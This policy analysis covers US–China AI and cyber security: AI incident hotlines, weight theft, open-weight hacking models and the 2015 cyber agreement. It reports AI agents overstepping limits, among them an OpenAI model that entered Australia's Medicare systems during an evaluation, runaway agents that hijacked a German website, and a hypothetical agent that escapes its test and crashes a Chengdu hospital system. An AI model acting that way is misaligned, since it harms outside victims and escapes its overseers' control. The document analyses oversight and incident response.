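On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Kimi and Mythos 5 performed about equally on three new ranges with stronger security than the old ones. Kimi had three successes and Mythos 5 had two, a difference too small to put Kimi ahead. On a harder version of the range, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. Neither model could break Zero Energy. Kimi refused none of the tasks, and each successful attack cost about $42 (Martin, *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s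 Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, 2026).

Moonshot published the weights in November, five months after Anthropic released Mythos 5. AISI therefore thinks the gap of four to seven months has broadly held. But the tools that become public after a five-month delay are now much more capable than they were in 2025. Britain's cyber centre expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, during 2027.

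A government can press its country's developers to hold back dangerous abilities before release. In October, Beijing proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of tools that use AI to discover flaws. The draft cites the danger to critical infrastructure and core government systems. Applying such rules to general-purpose models that anyone can download would badly hurt Moonshot and its Chinese competitors, but exempting those models would leave open the main route by which the capability spreads.

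A developer can also lose control of a model through theft. A model's weights are computer files, and a thief who copied them could run the model without the company's monitoring, as if the company had published it. The thief would also get the newest model without waiting several months. Distillation is slower and yields only a weaker copy.

Washington has more to lose from the theft of model weights because American companies hold the strongest models, and Beijing might be glad to have them. Both governments would be worse off if a criminal group stole a model and sold it. They could easily write a joint statement against stealing weights, but it would be hard to believe because the most capable thieves work for states.

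### Are "dangerous" Chinese models being used in attacks?

Bessent made this claim after the Shenzhen summit, but the Reuters report carried by AsiaOne includes no example of such an attack.

It is fair to call the leading Chinese open-weight models dangerous, since CAISI and AISI both found that they help with exploits and rarely refuse. Whether attackers use them is a separate question. In major cases where the model is publicly known, it has usually been American. Claude did most of the work in the 2025 espionage campaign, and OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

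That record is biased, however. Anthropic caught the espionage group because the hackers were using its servers. When someone runs Kimi or GLM on a private machine, the developer cannot see what they do with it, and investigators often cannot tell afterwards which model wrote an attack. Hugging Face could not identify the model its attacker used until OpenAI came forward. The small number of known cases involving Chinese models therefore partly reflects how hard their use is to trace.

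A November report on Chinese open-weight models by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) is mainly about the risk that American businesses will come to depend on them, but it includes an annex on Zhipu, now called Z.ai, and the Chinese military's cyber force. Ties between the two would be a good reason for suspicion but would not show that hackers had used Zhipu's GLM in a particular attack.

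Bessent is probably right that some attackers use Chinese models, because the models are capable, cheap and available to anyone. But he has not publicly shown that they do, and the evidence does not support the idea that the danger comes mainly from China. His remedy, a continued American lead, helps defenders who get early access to the best models and repair their software in time, but it does not help organisations that have yet to install last year's updates.

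### When the safeguards stop the defenders

Delangue told the UN Security Council that closed American models had refused to help Hugging Face. To analyse the attacker's log, the company's staff had to submit large amounts of real attack code, which triggered the models' safety filters because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

The team instead used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, and ran it on the company's own machines, so the stolen credentials in the log stayed in-house. It reconstructed the attack in hours, work that usually takes days. GLM-5.2 was useful here because it would process attack code, the same behavior that worried CAISI's testers.

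Roytburg reports that Delangue saw a greater risk in a few companies and countries controlling powerful AI than in the power itself. His company, Hugging Face, earns its revenue from open models, so he has an interest in that conclusion. The company was more careful in its own disclosure. It wrote that the experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models, and advised that, before an emergency, defenders choose and test a model they can run themselves.

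Developers can also approve known defenders in advance. OpenAI did this for Hugging Face after the breach, letting it use frontier models without the restrictive filters. Glasswing works on a similar principle. But someone has to decide who counts as a defender, and nationality is now part of that decision. Martin writes that in June the US government ordered Anthropic, under export controls, to bar foreign nationals from Mythos. A hospital in Shanghai with the same software flaws as one in Chicago would have to look for them with another tool, most likely a Chinese open-weight model.

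## How an incident channel would work

An incident channel would suit runaway AI agents better than espionage or crime, because no intelligence service will announce its own break-ins and no developer can see what a criminal does with a downloaded model. When a company loses control of an agent and it breaks into systems in the other country, somebody in the company's home country knows, or will soon find out, that no government ordered the intrusion. The home government could use the channel to tell the other government before it acts on a wrong guess.

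The two governments have so far described the channel only briefly. In New York on 10 November, Bessent promised rapid warnings about serious AI incidents, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not cover who would staff the channel, which incidents would qualify or what either side should do after an alert.

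A warning would have to get through six steps.

| Step | What officials have announced | What they have not |
|---|---|---|
| A company detects the incident | Nothing | What companies must monitor |
| The company tells its own government | Nothing | Whether it must, which office to call, how soon |
| Officials decide that the event is reportable | It must be "serious" | Any definition or set of classes |
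| The government sends a message | It will go directly to the other government, and quickly | Staff, opening hours, a deadline, the form of the message |
| The other government replies | Nothing | Any duty to answer, or even to confirm receipt |
| The two sides follow up | Nothing about individual incidents | Updates, evidence, a joint review |

Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, treats the channel as a voluntary measure without enforcement or verification. On that view, the blanks in the table are less worrying than they would be in a treaty, because a message can be useful even if nobody was required to send it. But an official who gets a call from a laboratory still needs to know whom to contact next.

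### From the company to its government

In June 2026, during an internal OpenAI training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, which belongs to Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes. The Australian government learned of the breach only in September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026).

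The delay could have come from slow detection, slow reporting or both. Australia waited about three months even though it is one of America's closest allies and the two countries have long-established ways of exchanging sensitive information. A hotline between governments saves time only after the company has told its own government.

OpenAI moved much faster in July, when it announced the Hugging Face breach within about a week, according to *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026). Hugging Face had already disclosed the breach by then.

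*Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Al-Sayed, 2026) explains why nuclear hotlines are an imperfect guide to this part of the problem. The nuclear risk reduction centres in Washington and Moscow exchange notices about weapons that the two governments own, so the sender can get the facts from its own armed forces. Frontier models, however, belong to companies. Washington encourages but does not require them to submit models for testing, and some recent break-ins became public only because the companies reported themselves. Al-Sayed, of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, considers a channel pointless unless the state also regulates the companies.

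An incident channel seems likely to be of some use even if reporting is voluntary. OpenAI did eventually disclose both breaches, and a company that has lost control of an agent in a Chinese network may badly want its government's help. But voluntary reporting will work worst when a company expects lawsuits or prosecution, which are likely to follow the most harmful incidents. A fairly short rule could require companies to call a named federal office within 12 hours of learning that an agent has entered an outside system without permission, and give some legal protection to those that report early.

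Beijing has more power than Washington to order its companies to report incidents, but those reports may still move up slowly. *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) describes a Chinese system in which information moves down more easily than up and people below the top have little authority. An engineer at Moonshot who found the company's AI agent inside an American bank's systems might have to convince several layers of superiors before anyone could warn Washington.

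Some proposals would involve companies. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, want industry representatives in the working groups beneath a standing US–China dialogue. OpenAI called in September for secure channels between governments and the operators of critical infrastructure, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Such channels would help a hospital or power company that needed a warning, but would do less to prevent an AI laboratory from delaying one.

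### Which incidents count

The American proposal in New York covered incidents that could affect national security. By November, Bessent was speaking of a serious incident involving the sender's own models. Officials would struggle to apply either phrase to known cases.

If the rule covered only incidents that reached the other country, Washington would not have had to report the Hugging Face or Medicare breaches, because the known victims were American and Australian. Washington would have had to report both if the rule covered every agent that broke into an outside system. American officials would then be regularly telling Beijing about failures at American laboratories, which would interest Chinese intelligence.

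Another difficulty is deciding which government is responsible for reporting an incident. Suppose an American company builds an agent on the open weights of Kimi, and the agent breaks into a Chinese port. Each government could say that the other should have called. Read literally, Bessent's wording might also have required Washington to warn Beijing in 2025 that hackers were misusing Claude, although Anthropic had concluded that the hackers worked for the Chinese state.

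According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the two countries have no shared criteria for when an incident deserves notice and no common understanding of how to respond, so one of them could misread a technical event as an attack.

The United States and the Soviet Union addressed a similar problem in their 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents. Each promised to tell the other immediately about any accidental, unauthorised or otherwise unexplained incident that involved a possible nuclear detonation and could create a risk of war. *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl 2024) proposes an AI version. The 1971 wording is useful because it would let a government send a warning about something it did not yet understand, without finishing an investigation or admitting fault.

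Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University has suggested a similar channel for the two armed forces, a hotline for messages about strange AI activity (Baptista and Chen, 2026, *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*). The sender could say that the activity was an accident, that nobody had authorised it, or that investigators did not yet know the cause. Jiang worries most that one country's defensive AI might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and that the other country might mistake the response for an attack and retaliate.

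Ruhl would also copy the part of the 1971 agreement under which each side gave notice of certain planned missile launches. For AI, each side would give notice of major training runs and new military AI systems. This looks much harder to obtain, because a rival can see a missile launch anyway, while the date and size of a training run are commercial secrets from which a rival could guess when the next model is due.

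Chinese proposals put more weight on definitions. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua told Lim and Kok that the two sides should designate points of contact, agree on classes of incident and set emergency procedures, so that officials could establish facts and intentions early in a crisis. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, from an account run by China's state broadcaster and known in English as Yuyuan Tantian, went further. It cited a person involved in the Chinese negotiations, who said that time had been short in September and that the two countries planned to take up specific questions in November. The account then listed three:

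- how to classify and grade AI risks, including what makes a risk "major" and which model behaviour amounts to a serious loss of control
- which incidents a government must report, how soon, with what information, and what should happen if it fails to report them
- how to place AI governance in a wider framework of exchanges, with full Chinese participation and a hearing for more countries

The second item would fill most of the gaps in the table. The third has little to do with warning anyone, and it could delay the other two if negotiators tied them together.

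A Chinese state-media account calls for consequences for a failure to report, while Lonergan and most American commentators assume a voluntary arrangement. A penalty would be difficult to apply fairly. Journalists and companies publish more about accidents in American laboratories than in Chinese ones, so Beijing would find it easier to detect an unreported American incident than Washington would to detect a Chinese one. By agreeing to a penalty, Washington would also be accepting blame when companies that it does not require to report stay silent.

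玉渊谭天 argues that later coordination is impossible without a common definition of major risk. Agreeing on definitions first could be slow, since the Brookings and Tsinghua teams spent years on a glossary even without the pressure of a crisis. The same article also gives a reason to start sooner, arguing that reported incidents build up a record of cases, without which nobody can work out how the risks develop. The governments could begin with one sentence like the one from 1971 and write the finer classes once they had some incidents to classify.

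Two notification speeds would probably be enough at first. If an AI agent might still be active in the other country's networks, a government would need to send a message within hours, even if the agent had done no visible damage. An accident that is over and affected nobody in the other country could wait for a regular meeting. Godek and Elmgren's proposal similarly has separate functions for urgent notices, routine exchanges of information and review after an incident.

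### Getting the other side to answer

The best-known hotline came out of the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Soviet diplomats in Washington had been handing their telegrams to a messenger, and Ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin later recalled hoping that the man would not stop on the way to chat with a girl. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a direct link the following year. Ruhl writes that their leaders used it during the Six-Day War of 1967 and after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and The National Interest's *Hotline Diplomacy is No Cold War Relic* adds the Yom Kippur War of 1973. Ruhl cautions that this evidence is limited, because most crisis messages are secret and nobody can rerun a crisis without the hotline to see whether it would have ended worse.

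Washington and Beijing have had a presidential line since 1998 and a defence telephone link since 2008. In 2016 they added a hotline for cybercrime. These lines have worked poorly, judging by the record Freeman and McFarland compiled.

| Year | Crisis | Contact |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | American aircraft bomb the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by accident | Jiang Zemin refuses President Bill Clinton's call for several days |
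| 2001 | An American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collide | China's foreign ministry takes 12 hours to answer the US ambassador |
| 2020 | Beijing fears an American attack before the US election | General Mark Milley reassures his Chinese counterpart over the defence link |
| 2022 | Nancy Pelosi, speaker of the US House, visits Taiwan | Milley and the US defence secretary cannot reach their counterparts |
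| 2023 | The United States shoots down a Chinese balloon | Beijing refuses the defence secretary's call |

They give three reasons for the unanswered calls. Chinese leaders think hotlines encourage American forces to take more risks near China, as a seatbelt might encourage a driver to speed. Chinese strategists also see a crisis as a chance to show resolve and gain leverage, which a quick, calming conversation would waste. Finally, officials avoid talking to Americans until the leadership has decided how to respond, which may take days.

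The seatbelt objection applies less well to an AI accident. China objects to the American military patrols themselves, and agreeing to a hotline seems to imply accepting that they will continue. The US, by contrast, claims no right to let AI agents get into Chinese hospital networks. But decision-making would still be slow, and China would still be tempted to exploit an accident that embarrassed the US.

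The success in 2020 is encouraging. Beijing feared what might happen next, and Milley had information about it. By the 2023 call, the balloon was already down, and the Chinese defence minister had little to gain from hearing the American side. A Chinese official with an unknown intruder still moving through a network would be in a situation more like the one in 2020.

A warning also requires less of Chinese officials than a negotiation does, because they would only have to read it and send it to the people who could act on it. Freeman and McFarland take up Ruhl's idea of a text line with a way to acknowledge receipt, so that a junior officer could confirm that a message had arrived without waiting for a political decision. The first US–Soviet hotline also used text, to give leaders time to read before they replied. In September, 凤凰网 quoted Bessent as promising a hotline or "incident line",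 which could mean either speech or text, though text is clearly better for warnings.

Each government would still need an office to staff its end of the channel. The arms control department of China's foreign ministry already handles AI, Baptista and Chen report, while the United States divides responsibility for AI security among the White House, State Department, Pentagon and other agencies. The American nuclear risk reduction centre is an obvious candidate because it works around the clock and already sends short messages in set formats. Its staff would need a technical office to call, since an arms control officer can't be expected to judge whether a list of network addresses makes sense.

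Kelly and colleagues advise the two governments to develop "a habit of talking" before the first AI crisis. The channel's operators could start by exchanging a daily test message, so that they would discover a dead line or an unstaffed desk before an emergency. They could also notify each other of minor accidents, so that a Chinese duty officer would have seen similar messages before receiving a serious warning.

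### An American agent in a Chinese hospital

In a hypothetical case, an American laboratory is testing how well a new agent finds flaws in medical software. The agent gets out of its test environment and looks for a working copy of the software to test. It finds one at a hospital in Chengdu and logs in through a rented server in Singapore, using a leaked password. While copying a database, it crashes the system that schedules surgery.

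The two governments have a channel only in the second version, where the laboratory also knows which federal office to call and a duty officer in Beijing may acknowledge messages.

| Hour | Without the channel | With the channel |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent enters the hospital's network | The same |
| 6 | The hospital postpones operations and calls the police, who see a very fast intruder coming from Singapore | The same |
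| 10 | The laboratory notices, stops the agent and calls its lawyers | The laboratory notices, stops the agent and calls the federal office |
| 14 | Investigators connect the server to an American account | Washington sends the time of entry, the addresses used and a statement that the agent has stopped and no US agency ordered the intrusion; Beijing confirms receipt |
| 24 | State security officials suspect American intelligence and put other hospitals on alert | Chinese engineers search for the same addresses and find a second hospital |
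| 36 | Beijing accuses Washington in public; American officials, who have heard nothing, deny it | Washington sends part of the agent's activity log |
| 48 | The laboratory tells Washington, which has to correct its denial | Technical staff compare the log with the hospitals' records |

Much of the harm in the first version comes from the denial at hour 36. The American officials believe what they are saying, but twelve hours later they appear to have lied, and to have arranged the laboratory's confession. The Hugging Face breach involved two American companies. In Nonzero's *Trump and the AI rational actor problem*, Stella Biderman, who runs the AI research group EleutherAI, says that if the same event had involved a Chinese model, "it would be considered an act of cyberwarfare".

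Besides calming people down, the second version gets help to the second hospital at least a day sooner. A Chinese official who distrusts everything it says about motives can still use its list of addresses.

The right-hand column assumes that the laboratory notices the incident at hour 10. If it does not notice until hour 40, there is no warning to send before Beijing makes its accusation. Bessent has described a line for warning the other side about one's own models. Letting the victim also use it to ask questions would be a small change, and it would help here. At hour 8, Beijing could send the Singapore address and ask whether it belonged to an American company. Washington could check with the leading laboratories in an afternoon.

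Such a question would be harder to answer if the countries were reversed. If an agent running on Kimi broke into the network of a hospital in Ohio, Moonshot could check its own machines, but anyone in the world might be running a downloaded copy. Beijing might honestly reply that it did not know. That reply would be of some use to Washington, though it would not rule out the Chinese government's involvement.

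Washington would also have to decide how much to include in its message. Suppose the agent had used an unknown flaw in the hospital software instead of a leaked password. Chinese engineers would want the details to fix it, but Chinese intelligence could use the same details against American hospitals. Kyle Chan of Brookings, quoted by EconoTimes, expects cooperation to begin with non-sensitive technical information. In the Chengdu case, that would mean sending the addresses first and withholding details of the flaw until the software maker had a fix ready, which would leave Chinese hospitals exposed a little longer.

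After 48 hours, the governments would know roughly what the agent did and whether it was still running. They would not have agreed on who should pay for the postponed operations, whether the laboratory was negligent or whether Chinese investigators could question its staff. They could discuss these questions in Godek and Elmgren's consultation after an incident. Godek and Elmgren model their dialogue partly on the two countries' maritime military talks, which they cite as evidence that such meetings can continue if the agenda stays narrow and both sides benefit. Freeman and McFarland's history gives reason to doubt this, because China has usually suspended military contacts after a serious crisis.

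### If Beijing suspects a cover story

Now suppose the hospital treats senior military officers. The American message again arrives at hour 14, but some Chinese analysts point out that an intelligence agency caught hacking would send the same message, and that a laboratory testing hacking skills is excellent cover.

Beijing confirms receipt and sends nothing else. By hour 24 its engineers have used the addresses, but the security ministry argues that the Americans wanted the officers' medical records. The activity log that arrives at hour 36 changes few minds, because an American company produced it and could have edited it. Bessent phones, but nobody takes the call. At hour 48 Beijing protests publicly, and its leaders are discussing retaliating in kind.

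Something close to this happened in 1999, when Clinton was trying to explain an accident. American officials said their planners had used faulty maps. Beijing never accepted that explanation, and a working phone line would not have made it more convincing.

Chinese officials would still have some evidence. If the warning had come before the hospital noticed anything, a cover story would be unlikely, because a spy whose operation is still secret has no reason to confess. In this example the hospital had already called the police, so the timing proves little. The claim that the agent stopped at hour 10 is more useful because Chinese engineers can check it on their own machines. If the intruder is still active at hour 20, either the message was false or the laboratory has lost more control than it realises. If the activity did stop at hour 10, that part of the message was true, but spies could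 also have ended their operation then.

Chinese analysts could also judge the warning by its contents. A list of every server and password gives away tools that an intelligence service would rather keep, so the analysts could reasonably count a full disclosure in America's favour. It would not be proof, because an agency might still sacrifice those tools to protect itself once the police were involved.

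They might also believe the intrusion was an accident and still distrust Washington. An American agency that learned of the breach at hour 11 could have exploited it before anyone sent a warning. The statement that no agency ordered the intrusion would then be true but very misleading.

Americans have the same fears about messages from China. In 2020 The Washington Times reported that American military and intelligence officials were increasingly worried that China could use new crisis lines to attack or deceive. A false warning might persuade a power company to shut down a healthy system, or distract its security staff from a real break-in elsewhere. Receivers should therefore investigate a warning and check it against their own records before disconnecting anything important.

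The target also affects how much time there is for such checks. A hospital can postpone operations while investigators argue. But if an agent got into a network that also served nuclear forces, leaders might have only minutes to decide whether they were under attack, according to the experts in Baptista and Chen's report. A warning that takes four hours to get from a laboratory to Beijing would be too late. Al-Sayed notes that the 2022 American nuclear policy review left open a nuclear response to some severe non-nuclear attacks, possibly including cyberattacks. To reduce that danger, Melanie Sisson of Brookings proposes that only humans be allowed to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or most important infrastructure. Her rule would restrain military operators, but it would not stop a company's agent that got in by mistake.

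A record of reporting earlier accidents is probably a government's best answer to suspicion about an ordinary one. If Washington had spent two years reporting small accidents that Beijing would never have found, Chinese analysts would have real cases to compare with the one in Chengdu. They could check whether earlier agents had chosen similar targets, and whether the activity had stopped when the Americans said it had. An intelligence service could still hide one operation among the accidents, but it would have to imitate them closely, and each further attempt would risk discrediting all the genuine warnings.

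## Limits on cyberattacks, and joint defence

The incident channel lets one government warn the other after something has gone wrong. The two governments could go further by limiting their own attacks or by defending together against attacks by others. They have tried a limit once before, in September 2015, when Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets by hacking. The evidence on that agreement is unusually good for a promise about cyber operations, because a private company counted Chinese break-ins before and after it.

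### The 2015 agreement on trade secrets

The White House's *President Xi Jinping’s State Visit to the United States* (2015) gives the terms:

- Neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of intellectual property by hacking in order to give companies a competitive advantage.
- Each would answer the other's requests for help with cybercrime in good time, collect evidence, act against malicious activity coming from its own territory and report back on the results.
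- Senior officials would meet twice a year to review how those requests were going, with a hotline for any that caused trouble.
- A group of experts would discuss rules for how states should behave in cyberspace.

Whether a hack broke the first term depended on its motive. A Chinese hacker could copy the design of an American jet engine for China's air force without breaking the agreement, but not for a company that builds airliners.

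The United States gave up very little, because it already said it did not spy on foreign companies to help its own. China promised to end a practice that had helped its industries, and in return it avoided sanctions that the Obama administration had reportedly been preparing. According to Lincoln Daily News' *Obama announces 'understanding' with China's Xi on cyber theft but remains wary*, Obama stood beside Xi and asked whether words would be "followed by actions", and he kept sanctions as an option.

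The count came nine months later in *Redline Drawn* (2016), a report by the American security company FireEye. It covers 72 groups that FireEye believed were based in China or worked for Chinese interests. It found 262 successful break-ins since early 2013, 182 of them at American organisations. FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) gives two of the monthly figures: more than 70 intrusions in April 2014 and fewer than five in May 2016. The monthly count seems to include every intrusion still under way, so a hacker who stayed in a network for a year would be counted 12 times. Part of the fall may therefore have come from victims removing intruders sooner.

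The timing suggests that the agreement did not cause most of the fall, which began in mid-2014, more than a year before Obama and Xi met. There was another drop just before Xi's visit, and FireEye suspected that someone in Beijing might have arranged the drop to avoid bad publicity.

FireEye preferred three other explanations. First, Xi was reorganising the armed forces and bringing their hackers under central control, while his anti-corruption campaign made it riskier for officers to use state equipment for private jobs. Second, public exposure had embarrassed Beijing, beginning in 2013 with a report by FireEye's Mandiant unit that traced years of corporate theft to one Chinese military unit. Third, the United States had applied pressure when the Justice Department charged five Chinese officers in May 2014 and Obama authorised sanctions on hackers in April 2015. Kevin Mandia, who had just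 become FireEye's chief executive, cited the embarrassment and the charges in an interview carried by NDTV.

Fortune (2016) raised the possibility that Chinese hackers had become better at avoiding detection. FireEye could count only the activity it saw, mostly on its customers' networks, so better hiding would make the fall look larger than it was. But FireEye sells protection from hackers, so it had little commercial reason to report that its best-known threat was shrinking. The fall was probably real, though its size is uncertain.

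The hacking continued. FireEye saw 13 groups break into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan between September 2015 and June 2016. In the spring of 2016, three of them broke into four firms connected with making semiconductors. Another group had collected files about navigation software from an American technology company. The agreement allowed hackers to take such files for the Chinese military but not for Chinese companies, and FireEye could not tell which they were for. A ban that depends on the purpose of a theft is therefore hard to enforce, even when investigators know what the hackers took.

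Fortune's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported that in June 2016, private security executives and government advisers thought China appeared to be keeping its 2015 promise. The US government later concluded that China had broken it. In December 2018, the Justice Department charged two Chinese hackers, whom it linked to China's Ministry of State Security, with stealing from dozens of technology companies, in some cases through firms that ran the companies' computer systems. Deputy Attorney General Rod Rosenstein said the thefts violated China's commitment. Beijing denied the charge.

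Other pressures had already reduced the hacking, and the agreement may have kept it down for a year or two. The threat of sanctions probably mattered more than the agreement's wording. By late 2018 the United States had, for other reasons, placed tariffs on about half of its imports from China, so Beijing had less to gain from limiting its hacking.

The 2015 wording would still be useful for frontier models. If a Chinese agency stole an American model's weights and passed them to a Chinese developer, that would be theft of a trade secret for commercial advantage, which Xi promised to prevent. The wording covers distillation less clearly, because a company that distils a model through false accounts may have no government support.

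### Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon

The two Chinese campaigns that have most worried US officials since then fall outside the 2015 promise. Volt Typhoon is the American name for a group that breaks into the networks of power, water, transport and communications companies. It leaves few traces because it relies heavily on administrative tools already installed there, a method known as living off the land. CISA (2024), the US agency for cyber security and infrastructure, assessed that the group was preparing for "disruptive or destructive" attacks in a major crisis or war with the United States. TSA (2024), the US transport security agency, described a change in Chinese activity from spying to preparing for such attacks.

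Salt Typhoon is a spying campaign. Its hackers got into several large American telephone companies and compromised the calls and text messages of senior officials.

China publicly denies such charges, but Chinese officials reportedly came close to admitting one of them at a secret meeting in Geneva in December 2024, separate from the AI talks held there in May 2024. SecurityWeek's *China Admitted to Volt Typhoon Cyberattacks on US Critical Infrastructure* summarises a Wall Street Journal report that the Chinese delegation connected the Volt Typhoon intrusions to American support for Taiwan. The Americans concluded that China wanted to scare the United States out of joining a war over the island. The account comes from unnamed sources, and the Journal called the Chinese remarks "indirect and somewhat ambiguous", as quoted in Schneier's *China Sort of Admits to Being Behind Volt Typhoon*. Most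 of the Americans in the room still took them as a tacit admission.

The public argument continued in August 2026, when American law enforcement seized internet domains belonging to two hacking systems, QScan and QTRouter. American officials say that a group at a private Chinese company ran both, and that its customers included the Ministry of State Security and the army (Uren, 2026, *China's Private-Sector Botnets Are Worth Disrupting*). QScan searched the internet for weak points, and QTRouter passed traffic through hijacked household and office devices to hide that it came from China.

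Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian replied the next day that the American statement lacked evidence, according to *China rejects US cyber smear* (Feng, 2026) in the state newspaper Global Times. Lin accused the US National Security Agency (NSA) of breaking into China's National Time Service Center, which keeps the country's official time, and of preparing to disrupt it. He said Washington had never responded.

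More outsiders have been able to examine the American charges than China's, because private security companies in several countries have tracked the Chinese groups accused. China's charge is still plausible. Since 2018, American military doctrine has openly favoured operating inside foreign networks before a crisis, and a clock that banks and power grids rely on would be an obvious target.

Neither government has offered to give up spying. The 2015 agreement left political and military espionage "fair game", as Fortune put it. Only that spring, the Americans had learned that hackers had taken the personnel records of more than 20 million people from a federal agency. James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, said you had to "kind of salute" the Chinese for it. Of the later campaigns, according to SecurityWeek, Washington considers Volt Typhoon an unacceptable provocation, while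 Salt Typhoon resembles what American agencies do to their own adversaries.

Hidden access to networks kept in preparation for war is even harder to trade away. If Beijing uses the threat to American infrastructure to keep Washington out of a war over Taiwan, it would want a very large concession in return, probably over Taiwan. Bessent and He Lifeng cannot negotiate that in a dialogue about AI. Each military would also fear that the other had secretly kept its access and would reveal it only on the first day of a war.

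Disruption by police and security agencies has not ended the problem either. Uren describes a cycle in which American officials discover a Chinese network, shut it down and watch another grow. In December 2023 they disrupted a network that Volt Typhoon used, and a sister network then more than doubled in size. In October 2026, *China's 'Volt Typhoon' quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta 2026) reported a three-year operation against government, defence and infrastructure networks. DiMolfetta's sources said utilities and Energy Department facilities were among those affected.

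### Joint monitoring, and laboratories that "police themselves"

In September 2026 the US wanted to discuss working with China to monitor AI-directed cyberattacks, according to a Reuters story carried by The Jerusalem Post, *US, China to discuss AI safety risks, cooperation on cyberattacks*. The US had also floated a proposal that AI laboratories in both countries "police themselves" and share information to prevent such attacks. Both points came from one anonymous source. A White House official told Reuters that no AI meeting was planned for mid-September, but Bessent and He discussed AI in New York on 20 September.

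Nobody has explained what joint monitoring would involve. In a modest version, each country would share details of attacks against it, including the addresses the attackers used, the programs they left behind and the time of each step. Sharing information about weak points would be dangerous, because an attacker could use a joint map of vulnerable hospitals to choose targets. The group behind QScan had a similar resource, a database of nearly ten years of internet scans, which let it pick out targets quickly whenever somebody found a new flaw.

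The laboratories could share more, because they see the models at work.

| What a laboratory could share | How it would help | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses and files that a runaway agent used | Others can look for the same agent or check their own | Very little |
| How an agent escaped from a test | Others can close the same gap | Embarrassment, and fear of lawsuits |
| Accounts closed for hacking | Others can refuse the same customers | Privacy law, and the chance that the customer works for a government |
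| Methods for spotting suspicious accounts | Others can catch more hackers | The same methods catch distillation |
| Instructions that defeat a model's safeguards | Others can test their own models | Hackers could use them before anyone fixes the problem |

A case from spring 2026 shows how useful the first row could be. According to the same Reuters story, runaway OpenAI agents hijacked a German website and turned it into a bulletin board for other AI agents. If OpenAI had found it early and circulated the address, Moonshot and Alibaba could have checked within minutes whether any of their agents had visited. The only commercial secret OpenAI would have revealed was its own mistake.

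Sharing detection methods is much harder because of the distillation dispute. Michael Kratsios has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to help create Kimi K3. China rejects such charges, as Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) reported before the September talks. To catch hackers, Anthropic looks for groups of false accounts, shared payment details and unusual patterns of requests, and it uses many of the same signs to catch people copying its models. If Anthropic explained its methods to Moonshot, which it accuses of copying, Moonshot would learn how to avoid being caught.

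The law adds other obstacles. Privacy rules limit what a company can reveal about its customers. American export rules restrict sending some hacking technology to China, although they exempt vulnerability reports and incident response. China's Data Security Law bars companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or police without official approval, so a Chinese laboratory would probably want permission before sending anything that might reach the FBI. A 2017 Chinese law requires organisations to support state intelligence work, so an American company would have to assume that whatever it told a Chinese competitor could reach the Ministry of State Security.

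That assumption is most problematic when the hackers work for a government. After the 2025 espionage campaign, Anthropic could hardly have asked Chinese laboratories to help it investigate a group it believed the Chinese state sponsored. A Chinese laboratory that noticed the NSA using its models would have the same difficulty asking American laboratories for help.

Self-policing also does little about misuse of open-weight models, because their developers cannot monitor downloaded copies. If American and Chinese companies made the same promise, the American ones would report far more misuse simply because they host most of their models.

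China has given no public answer to the proposal. Its foreign, science and industry ministries and its internet regulator did not immediately reply to Reuters. The September agreement included nothing on laboratories or joint monitoring. *What the US-China AI talks are really about* (Stan, 2026) cites a Nikkei report that AI-directed attacks were top of the American list for the summit, while Beijing wanted to reopen the subject of chip controls. Chinese officials may have been withholding a reply to gain bargaining power, or they may simply have disliked the idea.

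Chinese experts do not reject cyber risk as a subject for talks. In China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026), Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua lists AI-assisted cyberattacks among the risks the two countries share, which he separates from their competition over chips and models. He suggests measures for contact and notification, none of which would require a Chinese company to open its records to an American one.

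### Action against criminals

The 2015 agreement already included a plan for dealing with cybercrime, with promises about requests for help, evidence and regular meetings. The governments could revive it for AI with little new text. The obvious place to start would be gangs in third countries that rob both Americans and Chinese, because neither government would have to arrest its own people or explain why it had not done so earlier.

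Such gangs have already caused trouble for both countries at once. In November 2023 the Russian-speaking LockBit group attacked the American arm of the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China, disrupting trading in US government bonds. Both the US Treasury and the bank, China's largest, had an interest in keeping that market working. If AI lets smaller gangs attempt similar attacks, Bessent and He would be well placed to agree on quick information-sharing between banks and police.

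Cases inside China are less promising. FireEye described Chinese hackers as a mix of officials, contractors, patriotic volunteers and criminals whose interests sometimes coincide. The company behind QScan was private, but the FBI said the Chinese army was one of its customers. Asking Beijing to arrest the company's staff for hacking American hospitals would mean asking it to prosecute its own suppliers.

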